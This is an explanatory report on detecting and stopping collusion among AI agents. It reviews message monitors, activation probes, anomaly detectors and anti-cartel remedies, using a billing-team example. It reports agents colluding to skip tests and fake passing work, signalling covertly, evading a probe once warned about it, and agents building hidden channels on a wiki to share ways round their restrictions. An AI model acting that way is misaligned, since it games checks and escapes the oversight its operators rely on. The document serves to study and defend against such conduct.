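These experiments have a benchmark because their designers wrote the scoring rules. The shop owner has no benchmark for the best possible repair to her billing software. She can compare the team with and without a private channel, but the comparison would not reveal a habit that the agents learned in training, such as the testing agent always writing lenient tests, because the habit would affect both conditions equally. The developer would need another benchmark, such as a team with different training or a set of jobs that a trusted engineer has already done.

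The score can also hide collusion by a whole team. No agent on the billing team lost points when the team skipped the refund test, so the team's regret on that score was zero. The developer could detect the owner's loss only by checking something the reward didn't measure, such as whether customers could get refunds the following week.

A coalition that acts rarely is hard to detect from averages. If a pair gains 6 points by colluding in one job out of 20, its average gain is only 0.3 points. With the same variation between jobs as before, the developer would need about 10,000 jobs for the gain to reach twice its standard error. If the pair colludes only when a deadline is close, and does so in half of those jobs, its average gain in them is 3 points, and about 100 of them would be enough.

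## Looking for collusion in messages and inside the models

A single message can reveal collusion that might take thousands of jobs to show up in a team's results. If the coding agent writes "please mark the refund test as skipped", anyone who reads the message can see which agent sent it and what it requested. Human and model monitors look for such signs. Researchers have also tried to detect collusion that messages don't reveal by examining the computations inside the models.

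### What a monitor of messages looks for

Plain requests to break a rule are the easiest sign of collusion to spot. A monitor can also look for agents agreeing to keep something from the owner, giving one reason in private and another in public, or doing something other than what they said they would. Agreement alone is not suspicious. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, told their language-model judges not to count it as evidence of collusion when an agent sided with the majority, used phrases similar to a colleague's or openly held a firm view.

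The monitor has to read all the agents' records together. Suppose the coding agent writes on a ticket that the refund test sometimes fails for no reason. The testing agent then skips the test and cites the ticket, and the reviewing agent notes that no test failed. Each statement looks reasonable on its own, but a monitor that compares all three with the test program's output can see that the refund test failed every time it ran and that nobody checked the coding agent's claim.

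Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split among several agents got past monitors that checked one agent at a time, unless the defender knew which agents belonged together. In one of their own simulations, a committee had to decide whether to fix security holes in voting software before an election. Two members privately agreed to present the risk as low, and one then gave the committee what sounded like an independent technical opinion. The deal appeared only in the private messages, which the monitor could not read. The billing team's monitor should be able to read every channel the developer provides. Collusion can also leave no visible sign in the text, so a clean record does not prove that the agents aren't colluding.

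How much collusion a monitor finds depends on the information it has about what to look for. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) had language models read the table talk from 40 simulated games of blackjack. One of the four players secretly told a partner when to raise its bets in 20 of the games, and everyone played honestly in the rest.

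| Monitor | Colluding games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-32B, told to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, also shown examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for anything suspicious | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also shown examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
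| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of a different kind of collusion | 11 | 0 |

Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusive only when it was given the vaguest instructions. Cullen overgeneralises in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* by saying that the model did not produce useful results for this reason. With examples of the right kind, it made no mistakes. Even with examples of the wrong kind, it caught more than half of the colluding games with no false alarms. The billing team's developer should therefore show the monitor examples of skipped tests and unread approvals, but shouldn't expect it to be as good at spotting collusion that nobody has thought of.

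### How an activation probe works

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. For Qwen3-32B, the list has 5,120 numbers per layer for each piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They ran groups in which some agents colluded, and recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model.
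2. They labelled each agent as a colluder or honest and trained a linear classifier to separate the two. The classifier finds the direction in which the colluders' activations differ most usefully from the honest agents'.
3. They scored each agent in a new group by how far its activations lay in that direction.
4. They combined the agents' scores into one number for the group and raised an alarm if it passed a threshold.

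If $\mathbf{z}_j$ is agent $j$'s list of activations, adjusted to a common scale, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction, the agent's score is

$$s_j = \mathbf{z}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

With only two activations instead of thousands, a direction of (0.8, 0.6) and activations of (2, 1) would give a score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

Rose and colleagues compared five ways to combine the scores:

| Method | What it uses |
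| :- | :- |
| Peak Suspicion | the highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | a second classifier, which uses the scores' variance, range and mean as well as the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | a second classifier, which uses the agents' full activations, arranged in order of score |
| Activation Alignment | the average similarity between the activations of each pair of agents |

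Suppose the coding agent scores 2.1, the testing agent 1.9, the reviewing agent 1.7 and the orchestrator −0.3. Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and Deception Split is 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3. If the orchestrator had joined in and scored 1.7 as well, Peak Suspicion would stay at 2.1 but Deception Split would fall to 0.3, because no agent would stand out. The highest score is the best clue when one agent's score rises a lot, but comparing averages is better when several rise a little. Rose and colleagues know of no test that works best for every size of coalition and strength of signal.

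Deception Split also assumes that exactly two agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman avoid this by trying coalitions of every size and choosing the group $C$ with the largest value of

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{s}_C - \bar{s}_{\text{others}}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/(n-|C|)}}$$

where $\bar{s}_C$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{others}}$ are the average scores inside and outside the group, $|C|$ is its size and $n$ is the size of the team. For the original four scores, the best group of one has a value of 0.87, the best pair 1.3 and the best group of three 1.91. The method therefore names the coding, testing and reviewing agents, the three that let the skipped test through. It still can't detect a coalition of the whole team, because it needs somebody outside the coalition for comparison.

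### From committees to blackjack

To test the five methods, Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of simulations with three parts. They trained the probes on the first part, in which committees of four agents choose between two options. It has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, hiring and auditing. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should get a liver. Two members are instructed to favour the patient the hospital's largest benefactor prefers and to keep that reason secret. The researchers ran every scenario both with two colluders and with none.

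The second part has six group tasks with a different structure, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. The third is the blackjack game. The researchers tested the probes on both parts without further training.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On committees from fields left out of the training, four of the five methods reached 1.00 with every model. The table gives the results for the unfamiliar settings, with the average for the six group tasks first and blackjack second:

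| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.98 | 0.56, 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.99 |

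Activation Alignment detected collusion nearly perfectly in blackjack for three of the models, but for Qwen3-32B it did no better than guessing on the group tasks. Methods that look for agents with unusual scores generally did better on those tasks, except with GPT-OSS-20B. That model also refused to collude or failed the researchers' checks in every run of three of the six tasks, so its averages cover only the other three.

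Rose and colleagues emphasise that the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00 at blackjack. But they could identify the best method only after seeing the results, while a developer has to choose one beforehand. A developer who chose Deception Split would have got 0.99 with Qwen3-32B but 0.40 with GPT-OSS-20B.

One of the six group tasks closely resembles the billing team's work. A code writer and a test writer try to get a flaw past a reviewer and a deployer. The best method's AUROC was 0.96 with Llama, 0.73 with Qwen and 0.67 with DeepSeek. Each figure comes from at most six colluding runs, so the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

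Performance also fell in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight Qwen agents instead of four, Peak Suspicion's average on the group tasks dropped from 0.84 to 0.51, probably because with more honest agents, one is more likely to get a high score by chance. The blackjack results stayed close to perfect, though.

### What the probes respond to

Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues gave all four agents the same last prompt before the final answer and left the instruction out of it, but it remained in the colluders' standing instructions. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. That check can't rule out the problem, because neither half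 had received an instruction to collude.

Mohsin and Rahman directly tested for this problem and two others that could inflate a detector's results. They produced 2,500 runs from NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios, mostly with the smaller model Qwen3-14B, and another 1,476 runs on code review.

A detector that scores a run after the committee has voted may be detecting only the votes. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using anything from inside a model. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing, and the AUROC of two language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scored its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about this, since one passage describes activations from the discussion and another from the final recommendation. Rose and colleagues kept only the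 36 of 50 committee runs in which the colluders coordinated and both voted as instructed, so their results don't cover failed attempts.

A probe may detect the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction to collude, along with a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's did not distinguish these refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). They then trained a stronger probe, whose examples of innocent behaviour included refusers and honestly coordinating agents. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and recalculated the activations. In three repeats with other models or the code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

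The deletion also removed the messages in which agents had agreed or refused to collude, so the fall does not show how much of the score came from the instruction alone. Another comparison avoids this problem by using agents that received the colluders' instructions but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The stronger probe flagged 59% of the runs with these agents, 90% of the runs in which agents acted on the instruction, and 5% of the runs with agents that refused. It therefore seems to detect mainly that an agent has an instruction to collude and no note saying that it refused.

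**Comparing probes with monitors that have little to read.** In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To find out how much the public record could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman built a program that knew which option each agent supported in every round. It caught only 5% of attempts at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of innocent runs. They call this a ceiling on what the public record can show, but it is a limit only for monitors that track the agents' positions. Two of their text classifiers caught 18% and 20% of attempts, and one language-model judge caught 25%. The program's result still shows that a probe can beat a monitor of public messages even when the monitor reads them correctly.

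The next table shows how much performance survived when Mohsin and Rahman scored all 1,000 committee attempts before the vote, with refusers and honest coordinators among the innocent runs:

| Detector | Attempts caught with 1% false alarms | AUROC |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Probe trained on NARCBench's committees | 7% | 0.76 |
| The same method with new training data | 6% | 0.78 |
| Stronger probe, which mostly recognises the instruction | 86% | 0.99 |
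| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% | 0.91 |
| Best language-model judge | 25% | 0.67 |

For the probe in the fourth row, the researchers gave every agent the same instruction and told it that it could choose whether to take part. The probe learned to separate agents that joined from those that refused, and it could not use the instruction to do this because all of them had received it. After the researchers deleted the instruction and private messages, the probe still distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. The activations seem to contain some information about the agent's decision, but the probe misses more than half of the attempts. Its worst false alarms were on agents that had privately agreed to do something honest.

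Mohsin and Rahman did not repeat the blackjack test, where NARCBench's results were best. Rose and colleagues suggest that sending and interpreting hidden signals changes how the players process the conversation. But the colluding players had different and longer instructions than the honest ones, which might explain the result equally well. In 9 of the 20 colluding games, the partner's bets followed the cards only weakly or not at all, yet the probes still detected nearly all the games. This suggests that the probes responded to an attempt to signal, or to the instruction to do so, rather than to successful signalling. Researchers could separate the attempt from the instruction by adding players that receive the same instructions and refuse to follow them.

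A probe that recognises instructions could still be useful to the shop owner. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to skip the refund test, and both the coding agent and the testing agent read it. The probe's alarm would alert the engineer that something had gone wrong, even if she never saw the email. But the testing agent might have ignored the instruction, so she should not penalise it because of the alarm.

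### Looking for departures from normal

The probes described so far need examples of collusion to learn from. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe a detector called AcMAS that needs only examples of normal work to define what is normal. It averages the activations from those examples and measures how far each new response is from the average:

$$\delta = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

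where $\mathbf{h}$ is the agent's activations and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the normal average. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.12, using a separate set of examples, so a response with a cosine of 0.92 would pass and one with 0.85 would raise an alarm. About 50 normal examples were enough for good results.

In tests of AcMAS, some agents received misleading prompts, false results from tools or false memories. AcMAS detected 92 to 95% of these compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of the others. The best competing detector, which analysed how messages moved between agents, was much less accurate, especially when agents worked at their own pace instead of taking turns.

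These are tests of tampering rather than collusion, and one agent with a false memory can trigger the alarm without a partner. Because the code for AcMAS was not public, Mohsin and Rahman built their own version and tested it on their committees. It flagged 88% of the colluders, but also 85% of the refusers, 76% of the agents that coordinated honestly and 19% of ordinary agents. Their version may differ from the original, but it apparently responded much more to unusual instructions than to misconduct.

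A detector of this kind would miss lenient testing that the agents had learned in training, because the developer's examples of normal work would include it. Comparing the team's results with and without a private channel would miss it too.

### When collusion is rare

Detectors have the same problem as agents' reports about one another: if collusion is rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations between agents, and 100 of them are collusive. A detector that catches 90% of these, and falsely flags 1% of the others, finds 90 real cases and raises 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if $p$ is the share of conversations that are collusive, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

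$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 180 hours to check them all, or two hours for each real case. That may be worthwhile if a missed case could cost thousands of dollars, but the company should not punish an agent or shut down a team based on one alarm.

Applying published detection rates to the same 100,000 conversations gives a rough idea of what to expect:

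| Detector | Real cases found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Rose and colleagues' Deception Split with Llama, unfamiliar group tasks | 38 | 999 | 4% |
| Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe, 1% false alarms | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| The same probe, 0.1% false alarms | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| Mohsin and Rahman's stronger probe, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 100 | 41% |

The last row looks best, but its figures hold only if every real case involves an instruction the probe can recognise and few innocent agents have received one. AcMAS would do much worse than any of these. Its lowest false-alarm rate, 4%, would produce 3,996 false alarms if it applied to whole conversations. The rate actually applies to each agent's response, so a conversation with many responses has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

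Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely with any detector. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks, it has an 18% chance of raising at least one during the conversation. Rose and colleagues describe a way to accumulate evidence that limits the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation, but they have not yet tested it on a large scale. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for the whole discussion. Their live alarm caught 93% of attempts, usually in the same round that the instruction arrived, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

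A false-alarm rate from one setting may not hold in another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committees to code review, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%. Moving a probe from code review to committees gave 4%, which would reduce the share of correct alarms in the first example from 8% to about 2%. The billing team's developer should therefore set the threshold using honest jobs from that team. As in the search for rare failures, she would need about 300 such jobs to check a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to check 0.1%. NARCBench has at most 50 honest runs in each part, too few to measure either rate.

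Agents may also behave differently if they know about the detector. At a fixed threshold, Mohsin and Rahman's stronger probe caught 87% of collusion attempts. Warning the agents about the probe lowered this to 71%, and also telling the colluders to evade it lowered it to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents had not been trained to evade the probe, but agents could learn to do so if developers used it as a training signal.

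A second detector can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a monitor of messages also catches 90% of collusive conversations with 1% false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's. If the company investigates only conversations that both flag, it finds 81 real cases among about 91, so 89% of the alarms are right. If the monitor instead repeats half of the probe's false alarms, only about 14% of the alarms are right. Either way, requiring both flags misses nine real cases that the probe alone would have found.

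Using a detector where collusion is more common also raises the share of its alarms that are right. If one in ten of the billing team's jobs with a failed test and a close deadline involved collusion, about 91% of the first detector's alarms on those jobs would be right.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

Researchers mostly test detectors on agents they have told to collude, because this gives them plenty of examples and they know which agents were supposed to collude. The owner is more worried about agents that start skipping tests without being told to. A detector that depends on recognising the instruction to collude could miss these agents.

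Rose and colleagues tested their probes on unprompted collusion in a simulation designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault limited the length of their messages, so neither could send enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, the researchers judged that at least one agent had colluded, for example by accepting work it could not verify. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than guessing.

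The labels may be part of the problem. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly rather than colluded on purpose, and a single agent that accepts unchecked work has not necessarily colluded with anyone. Agents openly stated that they were colluding in only 2 of the 229 rounds, either in the reasons for their verdicts or in their later reflections.

Mohsin and Rahman found almost the opposite in runs that Shi and colleagues had published. Their probe did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50), while a classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. The two teams used different runs and probably different parts of the text, so how openly agents collude may vary even within one simulation. The developer should try a simple monitor of messages before building probes.

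Rose and colleagues also recreated part of the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents could find a request for help on a shared message board. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but these figures are very weak evidence because the researchers had trained the probes on one model and applied them to another with shorter lists of activations, cutting the longer lists to fit. There is little reason to expect the same position to mean the same thing in both models' lists.

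Another of Mohsin and Rahman's experiments gives better evidence that probes can work without an instruction. They trained collusion into some agents' weights by having a model imitate colluders' replies, with the instruction removed. They trained other agents in the same way on the replies of honest coordinators. In new committees where no prompt mentioned collusion, the stronger probe separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well on public messages written before any colluder had argued for the target.

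But thresholds from the earlier experiments worked badly. The stronger probe flagged every colluding run but also more than a fifth of the honest ones. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs. Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probes may have detected a trace of the colluders' replies rather than a goal. The agents had learned from collusion ordered by researchers, so the experiment does not show that probes would detect a habit the billing team developed on its own.

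The developer could collect more realistic examples by giving the team 500 practice jobs with the same instructions, a failing test and a close deadline. She could then train a probe to separate the agents that skipped the test from those that did not. If they skipped it in 2% of the jobs, she would have only ten examples of misconduct. More examples might not be enough. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiment, increasing the number of agents that chose to collude from 160 to 674 raised the share of attempts that the basic decision probe caught from 10% to only 14%.

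### Who can look inside the models

A probe needs access to the activations of every agent it checks. Companies that build their own models have this access, and so does anyone who runs a model whose weights are public. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally does not have it, although the company that supplies the model could run the probe itself.

Collusion is harder to detect from activations when a team mixes models. The shop might run its reviewing agent on a different company's model to avoid shared mistakes, but then perhaps nobody could see the activations of all four agents. Each model would also need its own probe or normal average. Activation Alignment would not work across the team, because the activations of different models are not directly comparable, and Sorted Concatenation would need a new design for every combination of models.

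Peak Suspicion would be easier to adapt. Each supplier could score its own agents, adjust the scores so that honest agents of every model had the same average and spread, and send the adjusted scores to the shop's engineer. She would have to trust the suppliers' scores. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman tested a team that mixed models. If one supplier refused to share its scores, a coalition of two could look like a single suspicious agent. The engineer could still have a monitor read the joint record of messages and actions, since that requires no access to the models' internals.

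## Stopping collusion once it is found

Suppose a monitor flags a private message in which the coding agent asks the testing agent to mark the refund test as skipped. The release is due in two hours. The engineer does not yet know whether the testing agent agreed, whether the coding agent had an innocent reason to ask, or whether the two have done this before. She has to protect the shop while preserving the evidence she needs to answer these questions.

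### The order of response

Someone who finds collusion among the agents can preserve the record, limit the agents' permissions, confirm the finding by a second method, have a person decide what to do, and then change the system.

The log may already be safe on another machine, but it does not contain everything that shaped the agents' behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which covers agents carrying a hidden malicious instruction, advises investigators to preserve outside logs and to record fingerprints of the model, startup prompts, tools, memory and stored summaries. In the billing team, the testing agent's memory file may contain a note such as "skip slow tests near a deadline". The engineer should copy the file itself before restarting the agents, which could overwrite it.

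The paper recommends containing the agents before anyone collects evidence, by revoking their credentials, cutting their outside connections and making shared storage read-only. That order is right if the agents are already deleting customer records, but if there are two hours to spare, the engineer loses nothing by copying the files first. Making the storage read-only helps with both containment and evidence collection, because the agents then cannot change the shop's files or the evidence.

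She should limit the agents' permissions more as she becomes surer that they are colluding. Idowu and colleagues suggest closer scrutiny after a weak signal, an audit or restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high. Suppose a broken release would cost the shop $1,000, and a delay costing $30 would prevent the loss. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a hidden fault is above 3%, while replacing both agents for $600 is worthwhile only above 60%. An alarm that is right 8% of the time therefore justifies the delay but not the replacement.

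*AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into an agent's own working loop, which could make the response much faster. This suits accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, better than collusion, where the agents under suspicion would be helping to run the response. Those agents should not have access to the control that blocks the release.

The engineer needs a different kind of evidence to confirm the finding. She can run the refund test herself and look for the skip in the test program's output. If the test was skipped and fails when she runs it, the message and the result support each other. If it passes several times, the coding agent may have been right that the test was unreliable. When the agents' words look innocent, a probe may help. *Breaking Bad* (2026) cites work by Bergen and colleagues in which probes caught cases of reward hacking (getting a high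 score without doing the task properly) that monitors of written reasoning missed. Because one method can miss what another catches, a clean result from one does not cancel an alarm from the other.

The owner then decides whether to delay the release and whether any customers need their money back. The engineer decides which permissions to restore, but she also set the team up and may prefer an explanation that doesn't blame her work. Idowu and colleagues recommend having different people tune the agents and control the alarms and penalties. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that an organisation should specify who approves new tools, who reviews model updates and who is responsible when safety gets worse.

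Replacing the model is usually not enough, because the new model would read the same memory file and might pick up the same habit. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends using a protected copy known to be good to rebuild every part of the system that agents can change. The survey's list of repairs includes deleting unsafe memories, returning to an earlier model version and adding the incident to future tests. The billing team's new test would be a job with a failing refund test and a close deadline.

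### Five kinds of remedy

Engineers can draw on measures long used against cartels and bid-rigging. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu and colleagues, January 2026, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) sorts these measures into five groups and suggests an equivalent of each for AI agents.

**Sanctions** make agents lose more from collusion than they gain. In a software team, they could be lower training scores, fewer permissions or exclusion from some of the work. Idowu and colleagues describe three degrees of exclusion. The coding agent might first work only on help pages under close supervision, then lose all work for a fixed number of jobs, and finally be removed from the team permanently. The main difficulty is attribution, because the engineer may know that the team skipped a test but not whether the coding agent's request,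 the orchestrator's pressure or earlier training was responsible. Idowu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to prove that a language model intended to collude rather than stumbled into a habit that was rewarded. Withdrawing the permission to skip tests does not require such proof, because no agent needs that permission to do honest work.

**Leniency and whistleblowing** reward agents that reveal collusion. A developer could waive the penalty for the first agent to confess, and could also add agents whose only job is to find misconduct. One kind watches without taking part, while another disturbs the work to see whether suspicious coordination persists, for example by giving the testing agent a new partner. Idowu and colleagues list false reports and unwitting collusion among the difficulties.

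**Monitoring and auditing** would give the shop a record of the agents' messages, actions and changes to memory. Some audits would be random so that the agents could not predict them. An auditor could also rerun a job with a communication channel closed. It is hard to tell coordination from correlation, since two agents built on the same model may make the same choice independently. An audit can also establish that a result was collusive without identifying which agent or training decision was responsible.

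**Market design** changes the conditions that make collusion easy. The European Commission had container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for price rises, which rivals could use to coordinate. In the billing team, the reviewing agent could submit its verdict before seeing the testing agent's, like a sealed bid. The developer could also limit messages to fixed fields or change the agents' partners after each job. These restrictions also obstruct honest cooperation, and agents may still signal through the timing or order of their actions. The restrictions can weaken the other remedies too, because an agent that can send only a ticket number and a test result cannot report a colleague.

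**Governance** covers who runs the system, who oversees it and how much it may do at each stage. Some regulators rotate their staff so that they don't adopt the industry's point of view. The shop could replace its reviewing agent from time to time, and let a new team work on help pages before it handles payments. A person should always be able to stop the whole team. Idowu and colleagues name scale and speed as the main obstacles, because agents can change their strategies in minutes while people take much longer to change rules. Automated overseers can keep up, but the agents may manipulate or collude with them.

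Idowu and colleagues did not test these measures, and they point out that these depend on one another. A sanction, for example, works only if the collusion is detected. The engineer would do best to start with the remedy that removes the cause she has found. If the agents skipped the test because skipping it did not lower their score, she would fix the scoring before adding any penalty.

### A written prohibition compared with enforced rules

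The simplest response would be to add "do not collude" to the agents' instructions. *Institutional AI* compared a prohibition of this kind with enforced penalties, using a Cournot game. In such a game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price $P$ falls as their total output $Q$ rises:

$$P = \alpha - \frac{Q}{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the price at which nobody buys, and a larger $\beta$ means that extra output lowers the price less.

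The researchers built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms could each make two products. In the version that produced collusion, each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. With Lin and colleagues' values of $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 2$, the firms have the following choice:

| | Firms compete in both products | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
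| :- | :- | :- |
| Total output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit per firm each round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market is profitable but not stable in a single round, because either firm could earn another $200 by making 20 units of its rival's product if the rival did not respond. In repeated play, Lin and colleagues' agents still divided the market without being able to message each other.

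*Institutional AI* tested three arrangements. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices. In the third, a public governance graph listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined, suspended or regaining good standing) and the permitted moves between them. One program checked each round's public data for signs of collusion. Another applied the penalties the graph allowed and recorded them in a log. Fines were 35, 75 or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200. Firms could recover their standing by competing again.

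The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two firms could use the same model or different ones, which gave six combinations, and each combination ran 15 times under each arrangement. The researchers rated every run from 0 to 4 by how much more concentrated the market was, and how much more specialised the firms were, than under competition.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
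| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The enforced rules lowered the average rating for all six combinations. The prohibition lowered the rating for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 runs each, that rise could be chance.

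As with audits, a penalty should deter a firm if the average loss from it exceeds the gain from colluding. In the example above, the gain is about $356 a round. The lowest fine would take $630 of an $1,800 profit, so the average loss exceeds one round's gain if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. If the fine takes the full $1,800, a chance of about 20% is enough.

The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough. The system acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms were mostly reacting to penalties after they had begun to divide the market. That may be tolerable when the harm is a few rounds of high prices, but the shop owner could lose customers' data at the first offence.

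The experiment does not show that the penalties themselves caused the improvement, because under the enforced rules each firm also received a notice every round with its status, its progress and advice to diversify its production. Under the prohibition, firms received only a fixed text with no feedback. A fourth arrangement, with the same notices but no fines, would show how much the advice achieved. The researchers had also screened several versions of the enforced rules before the main test and kept one that worked well.

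Another weakness is that the ratings used the same two measures, concentration and specialisation, that the detector penalised, so firms could have improved their ratings by avoiding the detector. Profits fell too, but fines reduce profits even if prices stay high. The main results do not include the price customers paid, which would have been a better independent check.

The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. One condition for regaining good standing is that the squares of the two firms' market shares add up to no more than 0.65. In the example, competition would divide each product about 64 to 36, but a split of 77 to 23 also meets the condition. That split would count as strong collusion on the researchers' scale, because each firm would still specialise heavily. Other signals might reveal the collusion, but a firm that knew only this threshold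 could choose a split that just meets it.

The market also had just two firms, which could not communicate. A program could judge them from a few public numbers, whereas no formula can determine whether a code review was honest. The billing team could still use enforced rules for events that software can recognise. For example, the software could automatically block the release if a test was skipped without sign-off, regardless of the agents' instructions.

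### Whether to close the agents' channels

The engineer could also close the private channel in which the coding agent made its request. Google DeepMind's researchers argue against relying on this. Their mathematics agents used the same shared channels to spread a cheat and to expose it. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes the researchers as saying that removing agents' legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". The researchers would instead give agents attractive channels that people can monitor, along with graduated sanctions and collective-choice rules.

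Graduated sanctions start small and increase with repeated violations. Collective-choice rules let those who must follow the rules help make them. The Next Web traces both ideas to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. DeepMind's researchers treat their agents' library of proofs as a shared resource. They doubt that repairing the checker after each new trick would be enough, because the agents exploiting it are fast and persistent.

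*Deliberative Curation* sets out escalating sanctions for agents: a warning, limits on how often they can act, suspension, and finally a ban. Since an agent may not remember its last warning, the system publishes each agent's status where the agent can look it up. In the billing team, the first unsigned skip might bring a warning, and the second might bring a rule that the engineer must approve every change to a test. Starting with mild sanctions limits the damage from a false alarm, but offences such as deleting customer records should lead straight to suspension.

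*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) offers some evidence on rules that agents make for themselves. Five agents managed a shared fishery and could propose and vote on rules, which the system then enforced. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of groups in which everyone survived by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to support all five, the advantage disappeared. Unlike the fishing agents, the billing agents don't suffer the consequences of their own bad rules. Near a deadline, they could vote to allow skipped tests, which would raise their shared score but harm the owner. Agents in her shop could propose rules, but she should decide whether to approve them.

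Agents do build their own channels when they have none. Clark describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the web without writing to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they left about 18,000 messages sharing answers and ways round their restrictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also built their own message board. Neither case shows that an official channel would have prevented this, because the agents were seeking one another's answers, which no properly monitored channel would have let them exchange.

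Isolating agents keeps a trick that one discovers from spreading to the others, as happened through DeepMind's library. It also leaves people fewer messages to monitor. Agents that can work separately, as in a search for security flaws, lose little from isolation, but the billing team would lose a lot because its testing agent has to tell the coding agent what failed. Isolation also prevents one agent from warning another about misconduct.

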